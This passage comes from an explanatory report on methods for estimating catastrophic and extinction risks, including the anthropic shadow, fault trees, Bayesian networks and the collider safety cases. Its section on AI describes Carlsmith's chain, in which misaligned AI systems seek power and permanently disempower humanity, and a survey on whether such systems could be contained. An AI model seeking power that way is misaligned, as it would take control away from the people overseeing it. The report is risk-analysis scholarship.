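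Peter Riley also used the record of smaller storms, assuming that the sizes of all storms follow a single mathematical curve. Beard and colleagues recount that Jeffrey Love compared his own estimate with Riley's and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

### The shape of the tail

The curve Riley assumed is a power law, which researchers also use for deaths in disasters. If *x*₀ is the size of the smallest event included, the share of events that reach size *x* or more is

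*P*(*X* ≥ *x*) = (*x* / *x*₀)^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. If α is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a power law for deaths from biological warfare and terrorism. Bagus assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution, in which very large events are far rarer than under a power law.

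The table gives an invented example. It shows what share of disasters that kill at least a million people would kill 10% of humanity, or everyone, under four assumptions about the tail. The exponential curve assumes that deaths exceed a million by an average of 10 million.

| Assumed tail | Share killing 800 million or more | Share killing 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 89 |
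| Power law, α = 1 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 720,000 |
| Exponential | less than 1 in 10³⁴ | less than 1 in 10³⁴⁷ |

A short record isn't enough to tell these curves apart reliably. Among ten recorded disasters, one would be expected to kill more than 10 million people if α is 1, and none or one if α is 1.5. Seeing one such disaster therefore gives a researcher little basis for choosing between the two values, yet they give extinction estimates that differ by a factor of 90. It also isn't obvious that either type of curve is right at the extreme. A power law with no upper limit allows for more deaths than there are people, while an exponential makes anything far worse than past disasters practically impossible.

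Extrapolation also assumes that the process behind the events stays the same. Beard and colleagues cite David Manheim's point that global travel, crowded cities and factory farming may make severe pandemics more likely than in the past. But the virologist Ron Fouchier has argued that because biosafety standards have risen, estimates based on old laboratory accidents may overstate today's risk.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

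In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a formula for the world's population, fitted to historical estimates:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* reports that von Foerster was not entirely serious and picked the day partly because it was his birthday, and that researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna to mark the occasion.

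The formula was fairly accurate for decades. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, and the actual population was about 5.3 billion. But for 2020 it gives 27 billion instead of 7.8 billion, and for the start of 2026 it gives 205 billion instead of a little over 8 billion.

The formula failed because, in it, the annual growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the population, from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, because people began having fewer children. By 1990 the formula had predicted the total population well for thirty years, but the 1990 total was close only because the population had grown faster than the formula at first and slower later. A forecaster who had also checked birth rates would have had good reason to reject the formula by then.

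### What can be learned from a record with no events?

Humanity's survival so far puts an upper limit on natural extinction risk. If the annual risk is a constant *r*, the chance of surviving *T* years is about *e*^(−*rT*). This chance equals 5% when *rT* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A rate above 3/*T* would therefore have made survival so far less than 5% likely, and statisticians call 3/*T* the 95% upper bound.

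*Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000 years, so the bound is 1 in 67,000 a year, or 0.15% a century, using a survival chance of 5%. The same formula gives Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's limits of 1 in 87,000 a year with a survival chance of 10%, and 1 in 14,000 with a chance of one in a million.

The true rate could be a thousand times lower than this upper bound. Concluding that there is a 95% probability that the rate lies below the bound also requires a prior. A flat prior, which treats every possible rate as equally plausible, gives that result, because multiplying it by *e*^(−*rT*) leaves 5% of the probability above 3/*T*.

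The same formula is of little use for new technologies because *T* is so short. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing human extinction, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% a year. That compounds to more than 97% over a century, so the record rules out almost no estimate of the risk over that period. For a technology only five years old, the exact version of the formula gives an upper bound of 45% a year.

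Even for natural hazards, the bound applies to people as they lived in the past. Hunter-gatherers did not depend on power grids or global food trade, and an infection in one band could not reach every continent within days. But modern people have vaccines, food stores and telescopes, so the present risk from nature could be higher or lower than the average over the past 200,000 years.

### The anthropic shadow

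Another reason survival may be poor evidence of safety is that nobody can look back on their own extinction, which is an observation selection effect. As a result, catastrophes severe enough to prevent observers from existing will be missing from the records that observers study, particularly in the recent past. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

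Suppose there are 1,000 planets like the Earth. Over some long period, each has a 50% chance of a certain catastrophe, which prevents intelligent life from appearing in 90% of cases. About 500 planets escape the catastrophe, and another 50 suffer it but still produce observers. Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50, or 9%, have a record of the catastrophe. Observers who pooled their planets' records and took 9% as the true frequency would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

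In general, if *P* is the true probability of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that observers appear in spite of it, the factor is

η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* calls η the "anthropic overconfidence parameter". It is close to 1 for events that almost never prevent observers from existing, and grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. The shadow would therefore matter most for the catastrophes that concern extinction researchers.

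One response is to use evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did this in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* for events that would destroy the whole planet or more, such as a change in the vacuum state of space that spreads at the speed of light. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. The Moon offers a similar check for asteroids, because it keeps its craters whatever happens to life on Earth. *NEOMOD 3* finds that the impact rate from its modern asteroid count lies roughly between two crater-based estimates. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors also found their bound consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, whose disappearance people can observe.

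In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim that the shadow biases risk estimates at all. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 planets are safe and all produce observers, while another 1,000 are so dangerous that only 10 do. Of the 1,010 planets with observers, 99% are safe. People on one of these planets could never have observed their own extinction, but they still have excellent reason to think that their planet is safe. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can likewise reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

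A defender of the anthropic shadow can change the example so that either every planet in the universe is safe or every planet is dangerous, and the universe is so large that some observers will exist either way. Observers with a clean record would then exist in both cases, and it is less clear that such a record is evidence about which case they are in. That depends on whether a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people like them exist, and philosophers disagree about this. The dispute affects inferences from survival alone, but it makes little difference to asteroid estimates, because astronomers can count the asteroids that are there now.

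### Near misses

When disasters are too rare to count, there may still be enough close calls to help estimate the risk. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeller, recommends including close calls in the analysis. Beard and colleagues explain his idea with an example in which asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of records would have a 67% chance of containing no impacts, in which case an analyst who counted only impacts would put the rate at zero.

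Suppose the analyst also counts asteroids that pass within ten Earth radii of the Earth's centre. The circle they cross has 100 times the area of the Earth's disc, so, ignoring gravity, there should be about 100 passes for every impact. At the true rate, a century of records would contain about 40 passes, typically varying by about six through chance. Dividing the count by 100 therefore estimates the impact rate to within roughly 16%, even if no asteroid of that size has ever hit.

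The same calculation works with real data. NASA counted 172 known asteroids that came closer than the Moon in the year to August 2025. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so asteroids like these should hit the Earth about once per 3,600 passes, or once every 21 years. The true rate must be higher, because the Earth's gravity pulls some asteroids in and telescopes miss many small ones.

Woo has found useful near misses in shipping, aviation and terrorism, and other researchers have applied the idea to nuclear war. But for nuclear war, nothing equivalent to the area of a circle determines how many false alarms or international crises it takes to produce one war. If there have been ten serious nuclear crises, a 1% chance of war in each implies a total risk of about 10%, and a 20% chance implies about 89%. Someone has to estimate that conditional probability, usually from the fact that none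 of the crises ended in war. This fact fits 1% better than it fits higher figures, but it hardly excludes 10%.

### The doomsday argument as a prior

A formula expresses the doomsday argument in years. If people today are equally likely to be living at any point in human history, and that history has lasted *T* years so far, the probability that it will end within the next *t* years is *t* / (*T* + *t*). If *T* is 200,000 years, the probability for the next century is 0.05%.

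Counting births instead of years changes the result. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born so far. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, another 13 billion will be born in the next century. The probability that the last human birth will be among them is 13 / (117 + 13), or 10%, which is 200 times the figure from counting years. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument with a more elaborate Bayesian calculation and concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2%, or 18% a century.

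Some writers, including the philosopher John Leslie, have used the argument to set a prior and then adjusted it using evidence about actual dangers. The adjustment may not bring the two versions much closer together. If the evidence favours survival through the century by 10 to 1, a prior of 10% falls to 1.1% and a prior of 0.05% falls to 0.005%. The two estimates still differ by a factor of about 200, entirely because one counts births and the other counts years.

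## What do causal models add, and what if the model is wrong?

There have been no AI takeovers or nuclear wars between great powers, so analysts can't estimate their probability from past frequency. But they can work out what would have to happen before such a catastrophe. Some of those earlier events, such as false alarms and laboratory accidents, have happened many times, so there may be data on them. A causal model combines the probabilities of the earlier events into a probability for the catastrophe.

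### Chains, trees and networks

The simplest model is a chain. Suppose an analyst thinks that a nuclear war would begin with a crisis, in which one side then uses a nuclear weapon, after which the fighting escalates:

*P*(full-scale war) = *P*(crisis) × *P*(weapon used | crisis) × *P*(full-scale war | weapon used)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second and third probabilities are conditional, so the analyst has to estimate each for a world in which the earlier steps have happened. If the three probabilities are 5% a year, 10% and 30% (all invented), the risk is 0.15% a year, or about 14% a century.

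A fault tree allows for more than one cause. The analyst starts with the unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). The first large-scale use of fault trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It also used event trees, which start from an initial failure and work forwards through its possible consequences.

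Two kinds of gate join the branches of a fault tree. At an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. Suppose that in a given year there is a 10% chance of a serious false alarm from early-warning satellites and a 20% chance of one from radar. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

10% + 20% − (10% × 20%) = 28%

The subtraction avoids counting twice the years with both alarms. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur. Suppose a false alarm leads to a launch only if the staff fail to spot the error in time, which has a 1% chance, and the leaders then decide to fire, which has a 10% chance. If these are also independent, the chance of both is 0.1%. The risk of a launch on a false alarm is then 28% × 0.1%, or about 1 in 3,600 a year.

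Dependence between causes lowers the result at the OR gate and raises it at the AND gate, where the difference can be much larger. If solar storms set off the satellites and the radar together, so that every satellite alarm comes with a radar alarm, the OR gate gives 20% instead of 28%.

A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose there is an international crisis 10% of the time, and that a crisis makes both errors at the AND gate more likely:

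| | In a crisis | In calm times | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff miss the error | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Leaders decide to fire | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Both | 3.0% | 0.025% | 0.33% |

The overall chance of each error is the same as before, but the chance of both is now 0.33% instead of 0.1%. The yearly risk of a launch rises from 1 in 3,600 to about 1 in 1,100 because the two safeguards tend to fail together.

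The network also shows how evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. If an observer learns only that the staff have missed an error, the probability of a crisis rises from 10% to 55%, and the probability that the leaders will fire rises from 10% to 33%. An analyst who built a chain and used 33% for the second step would also get the right answer. Multiplying the overall figures of 1% and 10% would be a mistake, because it treats the two events as independent.

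*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for unprecedented events because they do not need a history of catastrophes. Experts can supply a range of plausible values for each variable, but the number of values they must estimate grows quickly with the number of causes. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 conditional probabilities, one for each combination. Jackson and colleagues list this among the main limits of the method, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts.

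### Nuclear war and laboratory pandemics

Beard and colleagues report that the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman multiplied the probabilities of four events in sequence to estimate the risk that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 would lead to nuclear war. They note that he openly chose his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist". Multiplying the probabilities does not correct for this choice, because a low value at any step lowers the result in proportion.

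Errors in a chain of probabilities also compound. If each of four probabilities is three times too high, their product is 81 times too high. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used a fault tree to study inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles. Some information about false alarms is public, but no country has ever launched nuclear missiles in response to one, so the probability that leaders would do so has to come largely from judgement.

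The widest disagreement that Beard and colleagues describe is about research on influenza viruses that scientists have altered, for example to spread more easily. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that this research would cause a pandemic, and so did the virologist Ron Fouchier. Both sides used the same simple model, in which someone catches the virus in a laboratory and containment then fails, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. If that disagreement were split evenly between the two steps, they would differ by a factor of more than 3,000 on each.

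The model can't settle how far to adjust old accident records for Fouchier's point about rising safety standards, which is a matter of judgement. But it makes the dispute easier to examine, because readers can see the inputs behind the two conflicting answers and look for data on how often laboratory workers become infected and how often an infection would spread.

### A six-step estimate for AI

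The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied a chain to AI in 2021. In his model, a catastrophe by 2070 requires six things:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that reliably do what people intend are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the flawed systems seek power in harmful ways.
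5. They gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe.

He multiplied his probabilities for the six steps and got about 5%, which he later revised to about 10%. If all six steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 61% to produce the first estimate and 68% to produce the second. Few people could give a good reason for choosing 68% over 61% for the behaviour of future AI systems, but making that change at every step doubles the estimate.

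A common objection is that long chains of steps push the final estimate down. People tend to give moderate probabilities to steps they are unsure about. At 70% a step, three steps give 34%, six give 12% and ten give 3%. In principle the number of steps should not matter, because an analyst who splits a 70% step into two equally likely steps should give each about 84%, which keeps the product the same. But people may not raise their estimates enough when there are more steps, and they may forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have happened.

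The same habit can produce high estimates of risk. If someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each a 61% chance, the estimated chance of survival is about 5% and of catastrophe about 95%. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. If one route carried a 5% risk and a second, independent route carried another 5%, the total would be almost 10%.

On the other hand, people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than its parts allow, which is called the conjunction fallacy. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can correct this error. One way to test for both problems is to ask people for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step. Bates, a health economist, did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk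 about a modified version of Carlsmith's chain, which had no deadline and assumed that someone would invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

| Step, given the ones before | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
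| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Direct answer about the total** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The direct answers were higher than the products, as the objection to long chains predicts, but only by about a quarter for the whole group and a third for the experts. The self-described experts may also have been more worried to begin with, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study it. Almost all the difference between the two groups came from the fifth step, on whether people could still contain a misaligned AI.

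### Does uncertainty make the risk smaller?

Bates did not accept 18.7% because he thought it didn't reflect how uncertain the probabilities were. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study the apparent absence of alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer separately picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Bates summarised the results by their geometric mean, which was 1.6%.

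The results tend to be low because a single low answer makes the whole product low, and no answer at another step can make up for it. If four steps each have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is 1.3%, even if a sixth step has 100%.

The simulation is correct about this, but 1.6% is the wrong summary for someone who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. In 1,000 such cases, about 500 would have the higher risk and produce 100 catastrophes, and the other 500 would produce one. The probability is therefore 10.1%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is 2%, and anyone who offered bets on a catastrophe at those odds would lose heavily. The arithmetic mean of Bates's 5,000 results was about 9.7%.

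That is still only about half of 18.7%, because the two figures average the answers differently. Bates calculated 18.7% by taking the geometric mean of the odds at each step and then multiplying. Using arithmetic means instead gives about 9.7%, without any simulation. The simulation gives the same result because, when the draws for each step are independent, the average product equals the product of the averages, however widely the answers vary, so uncertainty does not explain the gap.

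There are arguments for using a geometric mean of odds to pool forecasts from different people, but averaging over one person's uncertainty is a different problem. Bates acknowledged that the best average was debatable and cared more about the spread. He argued that governments and funders should plan separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and spend more on finding out which one we are in.

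The spread comes from mixing different people's answers, so this advice would be good only if the spread instead described different ways the world might be. Many of the 5,000 combinations may be sets of beliefs that nobody holds. Suppose half the respondents give 90% to both steps of a two-step chain and the other half give 10% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% for the first half and 1% for the second, an average of 41%. Mixing answers between people at random lowers the average to 25%. Bates warned that the method was "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated in this way. The result also depended heavily on extreme answers, and removing some of them raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

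### From benchmark scores to damage

Since 2025, researchers have built more detailed causal models of harm from AI, partly because regulators have begun to require them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, say there is no consensus on what those methods are.

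The research organisation SaferAI has published one of the fullest attempts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each estimates the yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

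They break the probability of success into a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Some steps have OR gates, because an attacker may have several techniques to try. They then estimate all four factors again, assuming the attackers have an AI system of a given ability. The factors are multiplied together, so if AI raised each one by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

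The inputs vary a good deal in quality:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The AI system's ability | Measured, by its scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench |
| The four factors without AI | Partly measured, from incident data and case studies, with adjustments by experts |
| The four factors with AI | Judged by nine experts for one scenario, and by a language model playing five experts for all nine |
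| The steps an attack requires | Judged by the modellers, with advice from security specialists |

Estimating real damage from a test score therefore requires judgement. Each of the nine experts had to make about 50 estimates for the scenario in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom, such as how likely an attack would be to succeed if the criminals had an AI system that could solve a certain Cybench task. The researchers had approached 43 specialists to find these nine.

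The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If its estimates of all three quantities were 70% lower, its figure for total damage would be about 1/37 of the experts' figure. In practice, the human estimates of how much AI increased total risk were in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

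In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two they reduced it. Murray and colleagues think these reductions are partly due to a flaw in the method, because the language model did not consistently reproduce the wide ranges of uncertainty in the figures without AI. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that other experts could identify the specific values they disagree with.

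A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), points out that a numerical forecast is easier to check than a word like "significant". If a model predicts ten times as much damage but yearly losses do not change, its developers know they have to revise it. So far, though, there is little data on harm caused by AI to check the models against. The researchers intend the method to cover biological weapons and loss of control as well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes related work by Luca Righetti, who combined historical studies, expert opinion and forecasting to turn AI test results into estimates of the risk from bioterrorism.

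Cyberattacks happen every day, and the SaferAI models measure their harm in dollars. For an AI takeover, there would be no incident data to fill the second row of the table, and the damage would be hard to express in any unit. Jackson and colleagues also point out that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. This is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for an AI system that people can use for almost anything, because a fault tree leaves out any failure nobody thought of.

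### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not adopt this number as their own, because it is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and let *A* mean that the argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

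The report gives only *P*(*X* | *A*), which is one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is slightly over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

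The correction matters only for very small probabilities. With the same assumptions about flaws, a claimed risk of 10% becomes 9.99%. Almost any other value would be higher than an estimate of one in a billion, so doubt about the argument nearly always raises such an estimate. Doubt would lower a claimed risk of 99.9999%. Even a proof that a catastrophe is impossible leaves some risk, because the proof may contain a mistake.

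Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. They give historical examples of each:

- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces additional heat.
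- **Model.** In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

Ord and colleagues looked at several kinds of evidence to estimate how common such errors are. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, and one study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. They concluded that a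 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation "does not seem unreasonable".

This evidence is only loosely related to the question. Rounding errors seldom overturn a conclusion, and a nurse on a busy ward works under different conditions from a physicist writing a safety report. But the retraction rate could also underestimate how often papers are seriously flawed, because some serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

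### The collider case

Particle colliders were a natural test of the argument, because physicists had claimed extremely low risks for them and the worst outcome was the destruction of the Earth. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. A 1999 analysis by Dar, De Rújula and colleagues put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their main evidence was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space and stars have survived them.

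Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this analysis. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported.

Experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this and still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

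The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and consume the Earth. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this with three arguments. First, several physical theories predict that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that stopped inside the Earth. Third, stable black holes without a charge would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

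Ord and colleagues praised this design because the later arguments still support the conclusion if an earlier one fails. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But as with the safeguards against a false alarm, the arguments might not be independent. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake common to all three, the chance that all three were wrong would be at least 1 in 1,000.

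Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought the safety case was incomplete. A disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster could be no higher than about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit. They saw no good reason to be so confident, and asked for further work by a group that included people from outside physics.

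The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe, which was the likely outcome whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

The remedies that Ord and colleagues propose are mostly ways of catching errors. Other researchers should repeat the calculations independently and try to reach the same result from different theories and models. If a model also predicts smaller and more frequent disasters, researchers can compare those predictions with the record of past disasters. One team can try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and the two can criticise each other's work over several rounds. Ord and colleagues believe such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

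### Are the corrections only guesses?

An obvious objection is that *P*(not *A*) and *P*(*X* | not *A*) are themselves guesses, so the formula replaces a careful calculation with two made-up numbers. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give *P*(*X* | not *A*). Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, distinguish incomplete knowledge from ignorance, in which nobody can meaningfully specify even a plausible range. The chance of catastrophe if physics is wrong in some unknown way may well be a case of ignorance.

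For a claimed risk of one in a billion, the guesses make a very large difference:

| Chance of a flaw | Chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 900 million |

The argument therefore cannot establish that the true risk is one in a million. But anyone who refuses to guess and uses the report's figure is treating the second term as zero, which is also a guess and a less plausible one. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the result stays close to one in a billion only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is well below one in a million. Anyone who believes it is that low should be able to give a reason that does not depend on the argument in question.

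Sometimes other evidence still supports a low estimate if the model is wrong. If astronomers' work on the orbits of 10-kilometre asteroids were flawed, the average impact rate of 1 in 1.5 million per century would still be a reasonable estimate. A 1% chance of a flaw therefore only doubles the risk for the next hundred years, from 1 in 150 million to about 1 in 75 million. For stellar explosions, whose risk Ord put at one in a billion, the only fallback would be the upper bound of 0.15% per century inferred from humanity's survival so far. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw could then add as much as 1.5 in a million to the risk.

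Ord and colleagues also consider whether their argument would make even dropping a pencil seem too risky, since nobody can completely rule out that it will destroy the world. They answer that there is no known way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel out. They accept that their own paper could be wrong, but even a reader who is 90% sure it is wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

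When estimates are as high as those for AI, allowing for model error can raise or lower them. Suppose someone gets 5% from a six-step chain but thinks there is a 30% chance that the chain is badly constructed. If they would put the risk at 20% in that case, perhaps because they suspect the chain leaves out other routes to disaster, their overall estimate should be 9.5%. If they would put the risk at 1%, their overall estimate should be 3.8%.

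## Which errors of individual judgement distort the estimates, and by how much?

Allowing for model error means judging how likely an argument is to be wrong, so even a careful calculation depends on somebody's judgement. Psychologists have studied the errors in such judgements since the early 1970s. They use "heuristic" for a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer quickly, and "bias" for the systematic error it can cause. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, collected the findings he thought most relevant to extinction. The experiments he cites were about other subjects, such as causes of death, bank tellers and clay embankments. There is much less evidence on whether people make the same errors, to the same degree, about extinction.

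### Remembered examples and first numbers

People who rely on the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked people how many people die from various causes. Participants greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, but disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study compared the errors with the coverage of deaths in two newspapers and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

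Another famous demonstration of availability has held up less well. Most people in a 1973 experiment wrongly thought that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in German in 1998, people's estimates followed the real frequencies but understated the differences between them.

Yudkowsky expects availability to make people underestimate the risk of extinction, because nobody can remember an extinction. Studies of people living on flood plains are consistent with this, since residents seemed to treat the worst flood they had experienced as the worst that could happen. But films supply vivid examples of things that have never happened, and Yudkowsky complains that news reports about AI cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. Someone who has seen many such films might overestimate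 the risk.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the number one starts from. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, then asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. People who saw a low number then gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw 65 gave 45%. Paying subjects for accuracy made no difference. In 2014 a large replication project with more than 6,000 participants found strong anchoring in all four of its anchoring tasks.

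Anchoring could push an estimate of existential risk up or down, depending on whether the person had last read Ord's 1 in 6 or a physicist's one in a billion. It can also make a range too narrow. An expert who is asked for a best guess and then for upper and lower limits tends to move outwards from the guess and stop as soon as the numbers sound implausible. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 questioned its experts in this order.

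### Detailed scenarios and long lists

The conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a story seem more likely, affects experts too. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

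In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, 89% of 88 students thought that Linda, a former student activist, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Critics suggested that the students had read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried a bet in which misreading was less likely. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and subjects could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls. About 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so cannot be more likely. The effect has replicated many times, but its size depends on the wording. Far fewer people make the mistake about Linda when asked how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers.

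A detailed story about how AI takes over could therefore raise an estimate too far. Yudkowsky points out that a detailed story about how the world will avoid a nanotechnology war could also lower an estimate too far. He also argues that extinction as a whole is the opposite of a conjunction, because any one of many causes would be enough, and that people underestimate probabilities of this kind. If there are seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52%, which is higher than most people would guess.

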